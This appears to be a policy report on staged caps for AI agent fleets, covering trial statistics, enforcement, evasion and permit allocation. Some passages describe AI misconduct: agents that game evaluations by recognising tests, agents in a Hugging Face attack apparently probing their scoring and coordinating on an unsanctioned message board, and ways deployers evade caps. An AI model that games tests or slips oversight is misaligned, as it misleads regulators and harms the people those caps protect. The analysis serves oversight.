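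The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, separately analyzed about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers, close to Waymo's own figure, and 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. In Austin, the rate of that second kind was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small. The researchers still relied on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. Other companies don't publish theirs, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

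Together, these analyses are strong evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer injuries on city streets. They don't show whether the cars cause fewer deaths, and Waymo says its cars haven't driven enough miles to judge. Waymo's comparison also doesn't cover freeways.

Waiting for better evidence can also lead to more deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* describes research by Kalra and David Groves, which found that releasing driverless cars once they were just better than human drivers, instead of nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years.

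### When the agents fail together

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant chance of harm, as O’Reilly's *Statistics for Business* points out. Agents that share a model may not be independent. The variance formula for correlated failures also gives an effective sample size, meaning the number of independent observations that would provide as much information:

*N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*]

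If the correlation *ρ* between agents is 0.01, then 1,000 agents provide as much information as 91 independent ones, and 10,000 provide as much as 99. A fleet of any size never provides more information than 100 independent agents.

Correlation between tasks similarly weakens the evidence. Suppose each task has a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, which doubles to two in a million if another task has ended in harm. This correlation of about one in a million reduces 3 million tasks to an effective 750,000. A clean record would support a claim that the rate of serious harm is at most roughly one in 250,000, instead of one in a million.

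The evidence against a fault that would strike the whole fleet on the same day depends on how many days the fleet has run, and hardly at all on how many tasks it has completed. After 30 days without such a failure, the upper limit on its daily chance is still about 10%. After three days the limit is 63%, even if 10,000 agents have completed 3 million tasks. To show that a fleet-wide failure happens less than once a year, a regulator would need about three years without one.

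Deployers can get more independent evidence by varying the conditions that agents share. A trial spread over 50 shops and four months exposes agents to more unexpected situations than the same number of tasks done in one shop in a week. Some conditions, such as the model itself, will still be the same for every agent.

### When an update replaces the agent that passed

An update changes the chance of harm, so evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. If a developer updates the web agent's model every two weeks, 1,000 agents complete only 1.4 million tasks with each version. A clean record for one version would support a rate of about one in 470,000.

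The deployer could combine the records of all versions, but this can hide a more harmful new version. Suppose an old version caused one serious harm in 27 million tasks and its replacement has caused nine in 3 million. The combined rate is one in 3 million, which is a third of the rate society's standard allows, even though the version now in use causes harm at three times the allowed rate.

Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases because splitting them would make its statistics less conclusive, and it uses a separate safety process to approve each new release. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring how many crashes the service has prevented so far, but a regulator deciding whether to raise a cap needs to know about the version that will run next.

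A faulty update from CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, shows how little a series of successful releases can prove. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company sent new configuration data to the security software on its customers' Windows computers. Computers that received it began to crash. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then it had affected about 8.5 million devices, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was less than 1% of all Windows devices, yet the crashes disrupted hospitals and airlines.

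CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a missing input. One kind of threat check was defined with 21 inputs, but the company's code supplied only 20. In tests and earlier releases, the 21st field accepted any value, so the software never tried to read the missing input. One of the July checks required a specific value there, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

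CrowdStrike released its program code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and finally to everyone, but it didn't do the same for configuration data. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company relied partly on a stress test in March and on the success of four similar releases in March and April. If each release counts as one trial, four successes leave an upper limit of 53% on the chance that the next one fails, however many computers ran each release.

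Staging would have worked unusually well here because the crashes were immediate and obvious. If CrowdStrike had sent the update to 1% of the affected devices and waited an hour, about 85,000 computers would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since added test groups and pauses between them, and its *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) lists these stages as complete by that August. The company also gave customers more control over when they receive such updates.

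A staged rollout of agents would have to cover instructions, tools and settings as well as models. A one-hour pause would reveal an agent that had stopped working, but not one that had started buying from fraudulent shops.

### When agents recognise the trial

An agent that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass any gate. Suppose the web agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing serious harm on a task when it believes nobody is checking, and causes none otherwise. If it recognises 99% of its trial tasks as tests, 3 million tasks produce about three serious harms, instead of the 300 expected if it recognised none. If it recognises all of them, the trial produces no serious harms, however many tasks it includes.

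It is reasonable to worry that agents will look for such clues, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored them.

A capped rollout is harder for an agent to recognise as a trial than a laboratory test is, because the customers, shops and payments are real. The deployer can lose this advantage by telling the agent it is in a pilot, or by using a special payment service during the trial. To keep it, the deployer should use the same instructions, tools and monitoring before and after the cap rises. The regulator can also watch for a jump in harmful acts just after each rise.

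Deployers can also distort a trial. If a company assigns 20 employees to watch its first 1,000 agents and still has only 20 when it runs 100,000, the trial tested a more closely supervised service than the one the company now runs.

### Harms that appear only in a crowd

A trial of 1,000 agents can't reveal a harm that only appears with 10,000. Suppose each agent tries to buy two tickets to a concert with 10,000 seats. 1,000 agents would take a fifth of the tickets, which people without agents may hardly notice. 10,000 agents would try to buy twice as many tickets as there are, and could buy them all before anyone else had loaded the page. Queues and other systems with thresholds can change just as suddenly as the number of agents grows.

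A regulator could raise the cap in smaller steps. Doubling it each time would take seven steps to get from 1,000 instances to 100,000, but would give an early warning if one website after another slowed down.

The deployer could also have all 1,000 agents serve a single city. If that city had 1% of the country's people, it would have as many agents per person as the country would with 100,000. This would show how agents affect local restaurants and shops, but not how they affect a national ticket site. Several cities would be better, because one city provides only one observation of how agents behave collectively at that density.

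### Does slower adoption teach more?

Two economic models disagree about how quickly to adopt a risky technology, mainly because they assume different ways of learning about the risk.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch to a technology that improves faster than the old one. The technology may turn out to be disastrous, and some sectors that have adopted it will then be unable to switch back. Let *μ* be the estimated chance that a disaster is coming, and *λ* the yearly rate at which it would arrive. While nothing goes wrong, the estimate falls:

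d*μ*/d*t* = −*λμ*(1 − *μ*)

The equation doesn't include the number of adopters, so people learn just as quickly when few sectors use the technology as when all do. In the paper's example, *μ* starts at 20% and *λ* is 5% a year, so *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and 3% after 40.

Because this information arrives over time anyway, the best plan is to adopt slowly at first and faster later. In the example, a disaster would trap half of the adopting sectors and do damage worth one to five times their output, and full adoption takes about 40 years. It takes almost 60 years if the technology improves faster, because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong.

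Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies adopt the technology too fast when they bear only part of the damage. A regulator can do better than the market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough. Similarly, a regulator might set lower caps for agents that can move money.

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, a draft for an economics conference, argues that the case for delay depends on the assumption that people can learn without adopting. Gans calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing. His model has two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that adopts it, *x*. If no harm appears, the estimate falls from *μ* to

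*μ*(1 − *x*)/[*μ*(1 − *x*) + (1 − *μ*)]

If the estimate starts at 20%, adoption by 1% of the economy lowers it only to 19.8%. Adoption by half the economy lowers it to 11%, and full adoption removes the remaining uncertainty.

If society can reverse adoption, Gans finds that it should adopt fully or not at all. The expected value of full adoption is

*b* − *μd* + *δ*(1 − *μ*)*b*

where *b* is the benefit in each period, *d* the damage if AI is harmful, and *δ* the weight given to the second period. With a benefit of 1, damage of 4 and a weight of 0.9, adoption is worthwhile up to a 39% chance of harm. Without learning, it would stop being worthwhile at 25%. The extra risk is acceptable because society finds out quickly and can stop.

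Irreversible adoption changes the advice. Gans compares first-period adoption with what would be best if nobody could learn anything:

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By adopting | Adopt faster | Optimists should slow down; pessimists may adopt more |
| In the lab | No change | Optimists should slow down; no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who expects the benefits to outweigh the damage even without further information.

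For the web agent, each model fits some harms. Whether a fleet of 1,000 agents is likely to reveal a serious harm within 30 days depends on how rare the harm is. If the rate is one in 10,000, the fleet is practically certain to reveal it, and a larger fleet would mainly add victims. If the rate is one in 100 million, 1,000 agents have a 3% chance of revealing it and 100,000 agents have a 95% chance. Faster adoption also reveals more about harms that appear only when many agents operate at once, which Gans says lab tests can miss. For a failure that strikes the whole fleet at once, the number of days in use matters most, as Acemoglu and Lensman assume.

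This supports starting small and expanding steadily, instead of keeping a low cap for years. Common failures show up in a small fleet, and the search for rare ones can wait until the common ones are under control. A small fleet is also easier to withdraw, because fewer customers depend on it. Neither model can be used to determine how long each step should last, because both use illustrative numbers.

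### Collecting the right evidence

A cap is informative only if the deployer reports how many tasks its agents complete each day with each version. Without that number, nobody can tell whether ten serious harms amount to one per thousand tasks or one per million. IIHS had this problem with Waymo's competitors.

The regulator should also collect data on lesser harms, which accumulate much faster. Suppose people dispute one in 1,000 of the purchases they make themselves. By RAND's formula, showing that the agent's rate was 20% lower would take about 124,000 tasks, which 1,000 agents would finish in just over a day. A real trial should last longer to cover different shops and seasons. Fewer disputes would be only indirect evidence about serious fraud, since an agent could get better at choosing the right kettle without getting better at spotting a fake shop.

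The best comparison group is applicants who lost a lottery for the agent, because they would probably resemble its users. If a lottery isn't possible, the regulator should choose the benchmark before seeing the results. Waymo, for example, has published the human rate of fatal crashes that it plans to use as its benchmark once it has driven enough miles.

As in many drug trials, an independent group should apply the stopping rule, because the deployer loses money each day the cap stays low. The rule should set the number of tasks, the minimum duration and the number of harms that would end the trial. Each new model should have its own count.

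Even a well-run six-month trial can't show that a fleet-wide failure will happen less than once a year. For that risk, the regulator has to base the cap on how much damage one failure could do, however good the agents' records are. If each agent can spend $200 before anyone stops it, a fleet of 10,000 puts $2 million at risk, and a fleet of 100,000 puts $20 million at risk.

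## How a cap could be enforced and evaded

A cap works only if somebody can count the agents and stop the extra ones. This is fairly practical when companies rent a model, because their requests pass through a provider that already meters and limits them. It is much harder when a company or government runs an open-weight model on its own chips. Even with rented models, nobody sees both how many agents a deployer runs and everything those agents do, so a regulator would need records from several companies.

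### Following one purchase

Suppose a user asks the web agent to replace a broken kettle. An agent platform, the service that starts agents and connects them to tools, launches an instance. At each step the instance sends a request to the developer's API, and a cloud provider's chips run the model that answers it. The instance orders a kettle on a shop's website, and a bank processes the payment. Each of these companies controls an enforcement point, a place where it can count agent activity and stop it.

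| Enforcement point | What it can count | What it can refuse | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent platform | Instances, sub-agents and uses of tools | A new instance or a particular action | Agents that the deployer runs elsewhere |
| Developer's API | Requests and tokens for each account | Requests above a quota, or a whole account | How many instances share an account |
| Cloud provider | Rented chips and, for models it hosts, requests | More chips, or access to a hosted model | What customers' own software does on rented chips |
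| Website | Visits and orders | A visitor or an order | Whether a visitor is an agent, and who runs it |
| Bank | Payments and their value | A payment | Which payments agents made, and any harm without a payment |

The agent platform is best placed to count agents. If an agent starts five sub-agents to compare kettle prices, the platform can record six instances, while a shop may see only one customer. But a large deployer may run its own platform, and the regulator then depends on records kept by the company it is trying to limit.

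The developer can check those records against the deployer's requests and tokens, but it may not keep that data for long. Ansari found that OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and offers a setting that retains nothing. If a regulator follows up on purchases for 42 days, as in the three-step schedule, the logs could be deleted before the last complaints arrive.

A cloud provider can also keep records that the developer doesn't control. Google's cloud service logs prompts and responses for 60 days for some of the models it hosts, including Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, regardless of the developer's policy. But when a customer rents bare machines and installs its own model, the cloud provider may know little more than how many chips the customer uses and how busy they are.

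The shop could limit agents more easily if each one carried a label that nobody could forge. Anthropic and Google already attach digital signatures to some of their models' reasoning so that their own systems can detect tampering. According to Ansari, no provider yet offers signatures that outsiders such as the shop could check.

A bank can refuse a payment before any money moves, but it sees only its own customers' payments. If the web agent's users have accounts at 500 banks, each bank handles an average of only 200 of the fleet's 100,000 daily purchases. To enforce a limit on the total, the banks would need to know which deployer's agent made each payment and report to a shared counter. If they reported every purchase instead of hourly totals, whoever ran the counter would learn a great deal about what people buy.

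### Which controls are ready

Ansari's September 2026 assessment covers 20 mechanisms for monitoring AI models in use, verifying what they do and restricting them. Ansari compared academic papers with documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud service, and rated how ready each mechanism was. Ansari judged 15 to be deployable now, two to be likely within two or three years, two to need perhaps five to ten years of research, and one to be speculative.

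Rate limiting is among the 15 because all four providers already publish quotas and reject requests that exceed them. But the top rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology commercially. The technology might still fail as a public safety rule, and a determined company might still get around it.

To examine evasion, Ansari rated each mechanism again against 12 kinds of adversary, which combine four roles (the developer, the deployer, the user and someone who retrains the model) with three levels of resources. Of the 20 mechanisms, 13 are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state.

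A state-level deployer is the hardest to control. Against it, 17 of the mechanisms are inadequate, three are partially adequate and none is fully adequate. The three partial ones are rate limiting, the signing of reasoning and tool use, and attestation, in which secure hardware proves which model it is running. The rating for attestation assumes that providers will build it into their model services, which they have not yet done.

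Most of the mechanisms fail because a state can run models on its own machines, outside any provider's quotas and logs. Ansari argues that rate limiting would still be partly effective, because the state would need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. This argument seems weak for a state with large data centres of its own.

These ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater rechecked seven of the 20 readiness ratings, chosen at random, agreed with five and was one step more cautious about the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. The second rater did not recheck the ratings of how well the mechanisms withstand an adversary, which the finding about state-level deployers depends on. That finding is still plausible, because a quota can't limit requests that never reach the provider.

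Most deployers are not governments, and Ansari rates all seven enforcement mechanisms, including rate limits and account suspension, as adequate against a deployer with few resources. A cap could therefore limit an ordinary business that rents its model, even if it couldn't limit a government.

### One deployer with many identities

A deployer limited to 1,000 agents might open ten accounts and run 10,000. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. A website that receives only messages can't distinguish ten deployers from one deployer with ten accounts. John Douceur showed in 2002 that such attacks are always possible unless a central authority certifies identities, as *Clear Human Web* (2026) recounts.

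AI agents make the problem of false identities worse because copying an agent costs almost nothing. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) notes that methods for proving that somebody is a unique human, such as biometric checks, don't work for agents, and that no current standard guarantees that agents can be told apart for counting. False identities can also distort the evidence used to decide whether to raise a staged cap. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that uses three identities to report good experiences with a fourth. A deployer could invent satisfied customers in the same way to get its cap raised.

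The best response to evasion is to certify deployers and hold each one responsible for all its agents. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes tying every agent's identity to a legal entity that has passed an identity check, so that creating each new identity requires real-world resources.

The cost of setting up a shell company may be too low to deter evasion. Suppose the web agent's deployer earns one cent per task and each agent completes 100 tasks a day. Another 1,000 agents would then bring in $1,000 a day, so a shell company that costs $500 to set up would pay for itself in half a day. To apply the cap across companies with the same owner, the certifying authority would have to trace who owns each one. That would add paperwork for small deployers and create a central record of who runs which agents.

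*Clear Human Web* offers a way to reduce the loss of privacy. A government that already holds people's identity records would confirm that a person is real, and websites would receive anonymous tokens instead of a name. Each person would get a limited number of tokens per site in a given period. If a ticket site accepted 20 tokens per person per day, a fan with 1,000 agents could start only 20 sessions a day.

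Tokens would protect the ticket site from one greedy user, but a deployer with 100,000 customers could still use as many as 2 million tokens a day. People might also sell tokens they don't need. Limiting the deployer's whole fleet would still require knowing which sessions belong to it.

### Two bills that would register or list agents

Two bills in the US Congress would give regulators or companies better records of agents, but neither is known to set a maximum number. Senator Mark Warner introduced one of them, the AI AGENT Act, on 21 July 2026, and the Senate sent it to its commerce committee the same day (U.S. Senate, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026). No further action was known as of 5 December.

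*Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, says the AI AGENT Act would create a registry for trusted AI agents at the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. The office's June discussion draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), would register agent providers, not individual agents. A register of 400 providers wouldn't show whether they ran 4,000 agents or 4 million. The draft also counts anyone who operates an agent only for personal use as a provider, so a long register could just mean that many people run one agent each.

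The draft would let an online platform with more than 50 million US customers set "reasonable thresholds" for the frequency, nature and volume of an agent's requests, charge a fee above them, and set usage limits. Any fee or limit would have to be proportionate to the cost, complexity and risk of giving agents access, and a provider could ask the FTC to review it.

Each platform would choose these rate limits for itself. In other respects, the bill would increase the number of agents on large platforms, because it would require those platforms to admit registered agents on fair and nondiscriminatory terms. If the government also wanted a national cap, it would have to decide which registered agents a platform could turn away once the cap was reached.

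Some agents might never use the official channel for access to a platform. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the bill doesn't address an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with a platform "as" the user. To the platform, such an agent could look like its owner shopping. Tech Policy Press also pointed out that the privacy and security protections the draft depends on were not yet in place.

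The Stop Rogue AI Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 9 September 2026, is more relevant to counting agents. *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Gottheimer's office, says the bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to write standards for finding, verifying and controlling agents. Under these standards, an organisation would track every agent on its systems, check who built and operates it, and be able to revoke its access at any time.

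NIST would have a year after the bill became law to write the standards. The bill calls for a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents", according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but federal agencies and contractors would have to follow them when buying and deploying agents. No further action on the bill is known, and Axios reported that AI bills had made little progress in Congress this session.

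An inventory would include agents that employees had started and agents inside other companies' software, which can be missing from a single platform's records. It would also supply much of the information needed for the reporting duty that could accompany an action cap. However, the published summaries describe a list for the organisation's own use and mention no duty to send the totals to a regulator.

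A third bill would let the government stop agents without counting them. The AI Kill Switch Act, as Congressman Ted Lieu's office (2026) presents it, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a major AI company to shut down, suspend or slow an advanced model that poses an unacceptable risk. Companies would have to maintain the technical ability to comply. An order to slow a model could reduce the work done by every agent that uses it through the company, including safe ones.

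### Open-weight models on private hardware

A deployer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines doesn't need the developer's API or a cloud provider, and it can write its own agent platform. That leaves only the website and the bank to enforce the cap. The developer could train the model to refuse to work without a valid permit, but Ansari explains that anyone who controls the model's weights can train that behaviour out.

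Large fleets would still be hard to hide. Suppose one server with eight AI chips can run 200 agents. A fleet of 1,000 would fit on five servers, which could stand in an office cupboard, while a fleet of 100,000 would need 500 servers and a lot of electricity. A regulator could require only the owners of large clusters to register them.

Deployers could respond by spreading their agents across many sites. Decentralised networks can already split the work of running a model among machines with different owners. If 100,000 agents ran at 2,000 sites, with 50 at each, no single site would look unusual. Inspecting all of the sites would be expensive and would disturb universities and companies that use similar chips for other work.

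Limits at websites and banks are currently the best way to enforce a cap on agents that buy things, because even an agent on a private server has to pay for what it buys. These limits also burden people who don't use agents. To find agents that pretend to be human, a shop may have to study how every visitor types and clicks, or require all of them to prove their identity. The limits also don't stop an agent that breaks into a computer, because it acts without the owner's permission.

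### Meters and speed limits in chips

Another proposal would build the limit into the hardware. A metered chip would have a counter that its owner couldn't alter. The regulator would issue a digitally signed licence for a certain amount of computing, and the chip would check the signature, count down as it worked, and slow down or stop when the allowance ran out. Ansari compares slowing or disabling chips remotely to a rate limit, and a built-in off-switch to suspending an account.

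Suppose one chip can run 25 agents. To allow 1,000 agents for a day, the regulator could license 40 chip-days of computing. Metering computing would cover even an open-weight model in a private building, but by itself it wouldn't show whether the computing ran a purchasing agent or a weather forecast. Like other caps on computing, this one would also allow more agents as models became more efficient.

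A speed limit on each chip is easier to get around. If the regulator halves the speed of every chip, a deployer can buy twice as many and do the same amount of work. The limit makes the work more expensive, but it caps the total only if the regulator also limits how many chips each deployer has.

No chip maker is known to sell AI chips with a meter that a regulator controls. Ansari's readiness ratings for related tools suggest how far away a reliable version might be:

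| Tool | What it would add to a meter | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation by secure hardware | Proof of which model a chip is running | 2 to 3 years |
| Hardware certificate for each output | Proof of which model and input produced a given result | 5 to 10 years |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proof that a computation was correct, without revealing the model or the input | 5 to 10 years |
| Energy measurement for each request | An independent check on the amount of work | Speculative |

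Nvidia already documents secure computing features for two generations of its AI chips, but none of the four providers offers them through its model API. Ansari attributes the delay to the providers' product decisions, not to missing technology. By contrast, producing a zero-knowledge proof for a frontier model takes far too much time and computing power for commercial use.

Even after a meter was developed, many older chips without one would still be in use. Their share of computing capacity could shrink quickly. Li found that capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. If that growth continued and every new chip had a meter, metered chips would provide about 62% of all capacity after one year and 85% after two. But the older chips could still do as much work as all the world's AI chips did on the day the rule began, so a deployer that wanted to avoid the meter would have plenty of them to choose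 from.

If chips accept remote commands, somebody who stole the regulator's signing key could shut down hospitals and banks along with the agents. Foreign buyers might also refuse chips that another country's government can slow, and buy from a supplier that doesn't install meters.

### Agents inside the developer's own company

A developer doesn't need a customer account to run its own model, so its internal agents may not appear in any of the records used to enforce a cap on customers. Ansari cites a legal analysis that found the EU's AI Act applies, with narrow exceptions, to systems a company uses internally, but adds that the practical rules for such use are undeveloped.

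In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, AI agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. METR worked out how many agents had taken part only afterward, in a follow-up investigation. Whoever enforced a cap would need to know that number while the agents were still running.

The best response is to put independent auditors inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes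 independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Auditors who could see the records of which jobs run on which machines could check a laboratory's own count of its agents. Suppose a laboratory has 50,000 servers that can each run 200 agents. The auditors inspect 300 servers, chosen at random and without warning, and find no unreported agents. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of the servers run hidden agents. But that 1% is 500 servers, which could run 100,000 agents. Inspecting 3,000 servers and finding no unreported agents would reduce that maximum to 10,000.

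Six people couldn't do thousands of inspections by hand, so they would need software that samples machines automatically. They would also need a complete list of servers, which they could check against chip purchases and electricity bills. They would need to examine what the agents were doing too, since a laboratory might claim that agents improving its next model were doing safety testing.

Auditors who count a company's internal agents would learn some of its most valuable secrets. The number of agents could reveal how much computing power the company has and how fast its research is moving, so the company might want to keep that number out of a public report. The auditors could give it to the regulator privately. But the regulator would need a legal right to this information before relying on it, because a company that has agreed to admit auditors might later change the terms.

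### Moving abroad

A deployer can also escape a national cap by running its agents in another country. Ansari points out that the user, the model provider's headquarters, the chip maker and the data centre involved in a single request can each be in a different country. Providers can keep a customer's requests within a region, but their records show where they accepted and routed each request and contain no measured location for the chip that ran it.

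The most practical way to counter deployers who move abroad to avoid a cap is to apply it where their agents act. Suppose France limits agents' purchases and a deployer moves its servers to a country without a limit. If its agents still buy from French shops, French banks could require the deployer to register and could refuse payments above its quota. This would burden small foreign deployers most. Some would stop serving French customers, and others would be tempted to pass their agents off as people.

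Under an international agreement, governments could compare records of where providers served requests and detect activity that no single country can see. They could notice, for example, that a deployer reporting 1,000 agents in each of ten countries is running 10,000 in total. Ansari considers this kind of monitoring especially suited to international agreements, but warns that records of individual requests are closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. Sharing only each deployer's hourly totals would protect users better but make false reports harder to detect.

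Countries without large data centres can't inspect the chips or the developer, and Ansari notes that much of the world can influence AI mainly through rules on how people use it. A cap in these countries would depend almost entirely on local websites and banks, which have the least information about how many agents are sending the requests they receive.

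## Allocation of permits and effects on competition

A cap makes permits to run AI agents scarce and therefore valuable. If a regulator hands them out according to past use, most of the value goes to the largest firms. An equal ceiling for every firm restrains the largest ones but gives them a reason to split up. Short-lived permits, with a limit on any one firm's share, would probably do the least harm to competition. In the United States, a cap required by law would carry much less antitrust risk than one that AI companies agreed on among themselves.

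### A cap or a tax

Instead of capping the number of agents, a regulator could tax each one. The tax would fix the extra cost of an agent and let deployers decide how many to run, whereas under a cap the market sets the price of a permit. If the regulator knew exactly how useful and how harmful each additional agent was, either method could lead to the same number of agents. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does better when the regulator doesn't know this.

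The marginal benefit is what one more agent is worth. It usually falls as the fleet grows, because deployers give agents the most valuable jobs first. The marginal harm is the damage that one more agent does. Suppose both are straight lines, with a slope of −*b* for the benefit and *d* for the harm. Deployers know what agents are worth to them, but the regulator's estimate is off by a random amount with variance *σ*². On average, a tax then beats a cap by

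*σ*²(*b* − *d*)/(2*b*²)

If harm rises more steeply than benefit falls, this is negative and the cap is better.

For example, let *b* be 1, meaning that each additional thousand agents lowers the value of the next one by $1 a day. The regulator expects 10,000 agents to be the best number and sets a cap or a tax to reach it. Each agent then turns out to be worth $2 a day more than expected. Deployers can't add any agents under the cap, but under the tax they add 2,000 before another one stops being worth the cost.

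| | Harm rises steeply (*d* = 3) | Harm rises slowly (*d* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of agents | 10,500 | About 11,540 |
| Number under the cap | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Number under the tax | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Daily loss from using the cap | $500 | About $1,540 |
| Daily loss from using the tax | $4,500 | About $140 |

The losses are the same if agents turn out to be worth $2 less than expected. If the two errors are equally likely, *σ*² is 4. By the formula, the cap is then better than the tax by *σ*², or $4,000 a day, when *d* is 3, and the tax is better by 0.35*σ*², or $1,400 a day, when *d* is 0.3.

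A cap works well for a booking site close to its capacity, because a few more requests can make the site far slower. Independent mistakes are better suited to a tax, because each instance adds the same expected harm however large the fleet is, so *d* is zero. If the web agent causes one $20,000 harm per million tasks, each instance does $2 of expected harm a day, and a daily tax of $2 per instance would make deployers take that harm into account. Making deployers compensate the victims would do the same, and the regulator wouldn't need to know the rate of harm.

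Harm that jumps at a threshold favours a cap only if the regulator knows roughly where the threshold is. Suppose a fleet above some size does $1 million of damage a day, and that size is equally likely to be anywhere between 5,000 and 50,000 agents. Each extra agent in that range then adds the same expected harm, about $22 a day. The expected harm has no steep section, so the formula favours a tax.

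Uncertainty about the harm doesn't by itself affect the comparison between a tax and a cap. But more capable agents may be both more useful and more dangerous, which favours a cap. If the errors in the estimates of value and harm have a covariance of *s*, the tax's advantage falls by *s*/*b*. In the example with *d* at 0.3, suppose agents that are worth $2 more than expected also do $1 more harm, and agents worth $2 less do $1 less harm. The covariance is then 2, and the tax goes from $1,400 a day better than the cap to $600 a day worse.

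### What a scarce permit is worth

Suppose that without a cap, deployers would run 20,000 web agents and charge 5 cents an errand. If a cap halves the fleet, they can charge more, perhaps 8 cents. Each agent does 100 errands a day, so every permit brings in an extra $3 a day. This is permit rent, profit from holding a scarce permit rather than from better service. Customers pay about $11 million a year in rent on the 10,000 permits.

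How the regulator divides the permits determines who receives this money. Suppose a large firm was running 12,000 agents before the cap, two mid-sized firms were running 4,000 each, and five entrants that have not started yet want 500 each.

| Rule for dividing 10,000 permits | Large firm | Two mid-sized firms together | Five entrants together | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal ceiling per firm | 1,250 | 2,500 | 6,250 | Split into several companies |
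| Shares based on past use | 6,000 | 4,000 | None | Run needless agents before the rule starts |
| Auction | Up to 10,000 | Whatever they can win | Whatever they can win | Buy permits to keep them from rivals |
| Tradable permits | Its starting share plus what it buys | The same | The same | Collect permits to sell or hoard |
| Growth earned by safety record | 500 at first | 1,000 at first | 2,500 at first | Hide harms or run many trials |

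If every firm had the same ceiling, the entrants would need only 2,500 of their 6,250 permits, and the other 3,750 would go unused while the large firm turned customers away. The large firm could recover much of its fleet by setting up eight subsidiaries. It would then control nine of 16 firms, each with 625 permits, for a total of 5,625. The regulator could prevent this by making firms with the same owner share one ceiling.

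If permits were allocated by past use, the large firm would receive permits worth about $6.6 million a year in rent, even if it had grown quickly by being careless. If the regulator announced the rule in advance, the firm could also run 8,000 agents it didn't need, raising its share of recorded use from 60% to 71% and its allocation from 6,000 to 7,143 permits. Basing the allocation on use at a date before the announcement would prevent that, but entrants would still get nothing unless the regulator set some permits aside for them.

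An auction lets the public collect the rent, but it can leave one firm with all the permits. Suppose a permit is worth $3 a day to any firm, but a large firm would also lose $1 a day from price competition if a rival got it. The large firm can then bid up to $4 a day, even if it is no better at running agents than its rivals. It might leave some of its permits unused to keep prices high.

If permits can be traded, firms can lease the ones they don't need to firms that do. An entrant with an equal share could lease out its 750 unused permits and earn $2,250 a day. Because this income would take little work, some firms might enter the market only to collect permits. The large firm could also buy permits to shut out its rivals, as it could in an auction.

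If each of the eight firms starts with 500 permits, the regulator can award the other 6,000 to firms whose safety records pass a test. This gives firms a reason to invest in safety, but it can favour large firms. The 6.3-million-task test takes a firm with 500 agents 126 days and a firm with 50 agents almost three and a half years. Small deployers that run the same version of an agent in similar ways could combine their results.

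An owner could also exploit this rule by splitting its business into subsidiaries. An agent that causes exactly one serious harm per million tasks has a 5% chance of passing. If its owner ran the test through ten subsidiaries, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would pass, and the owner could then expand that subsidiary. The regulator would therefore have to count all the owner's trials together.

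### Taxis, ride-hailing and radio spectrum

New York City limits the number of yellow taxis by requiring each one to have a medallion, a licence that owners can sell or lease to drivers. A medallion costs the city almost nothing to issue, so a high market price is good evidence that buyers expect permit rent. Medallions lost much of their value when ride-hailing apps began offering similar trips without them, which left many owners with debts they couldn't repay.

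Tradable agent permits could have the same problem. A permit that earns $3 a day brings in $1,095 a year. An investor who wants a 10% return would pay about $11,000 for it if that income seemed likely to last forever, but only about $4,150 if the regulator planned to lift the cap in five years. Permit holders would lose more than 60% of their investment when the regulator announced such a plan, so they would have reason to oppose it. A staged cap is supposed to rise when the evidence supports it, but a permit market would create a group of firms that profit from keeping it low.

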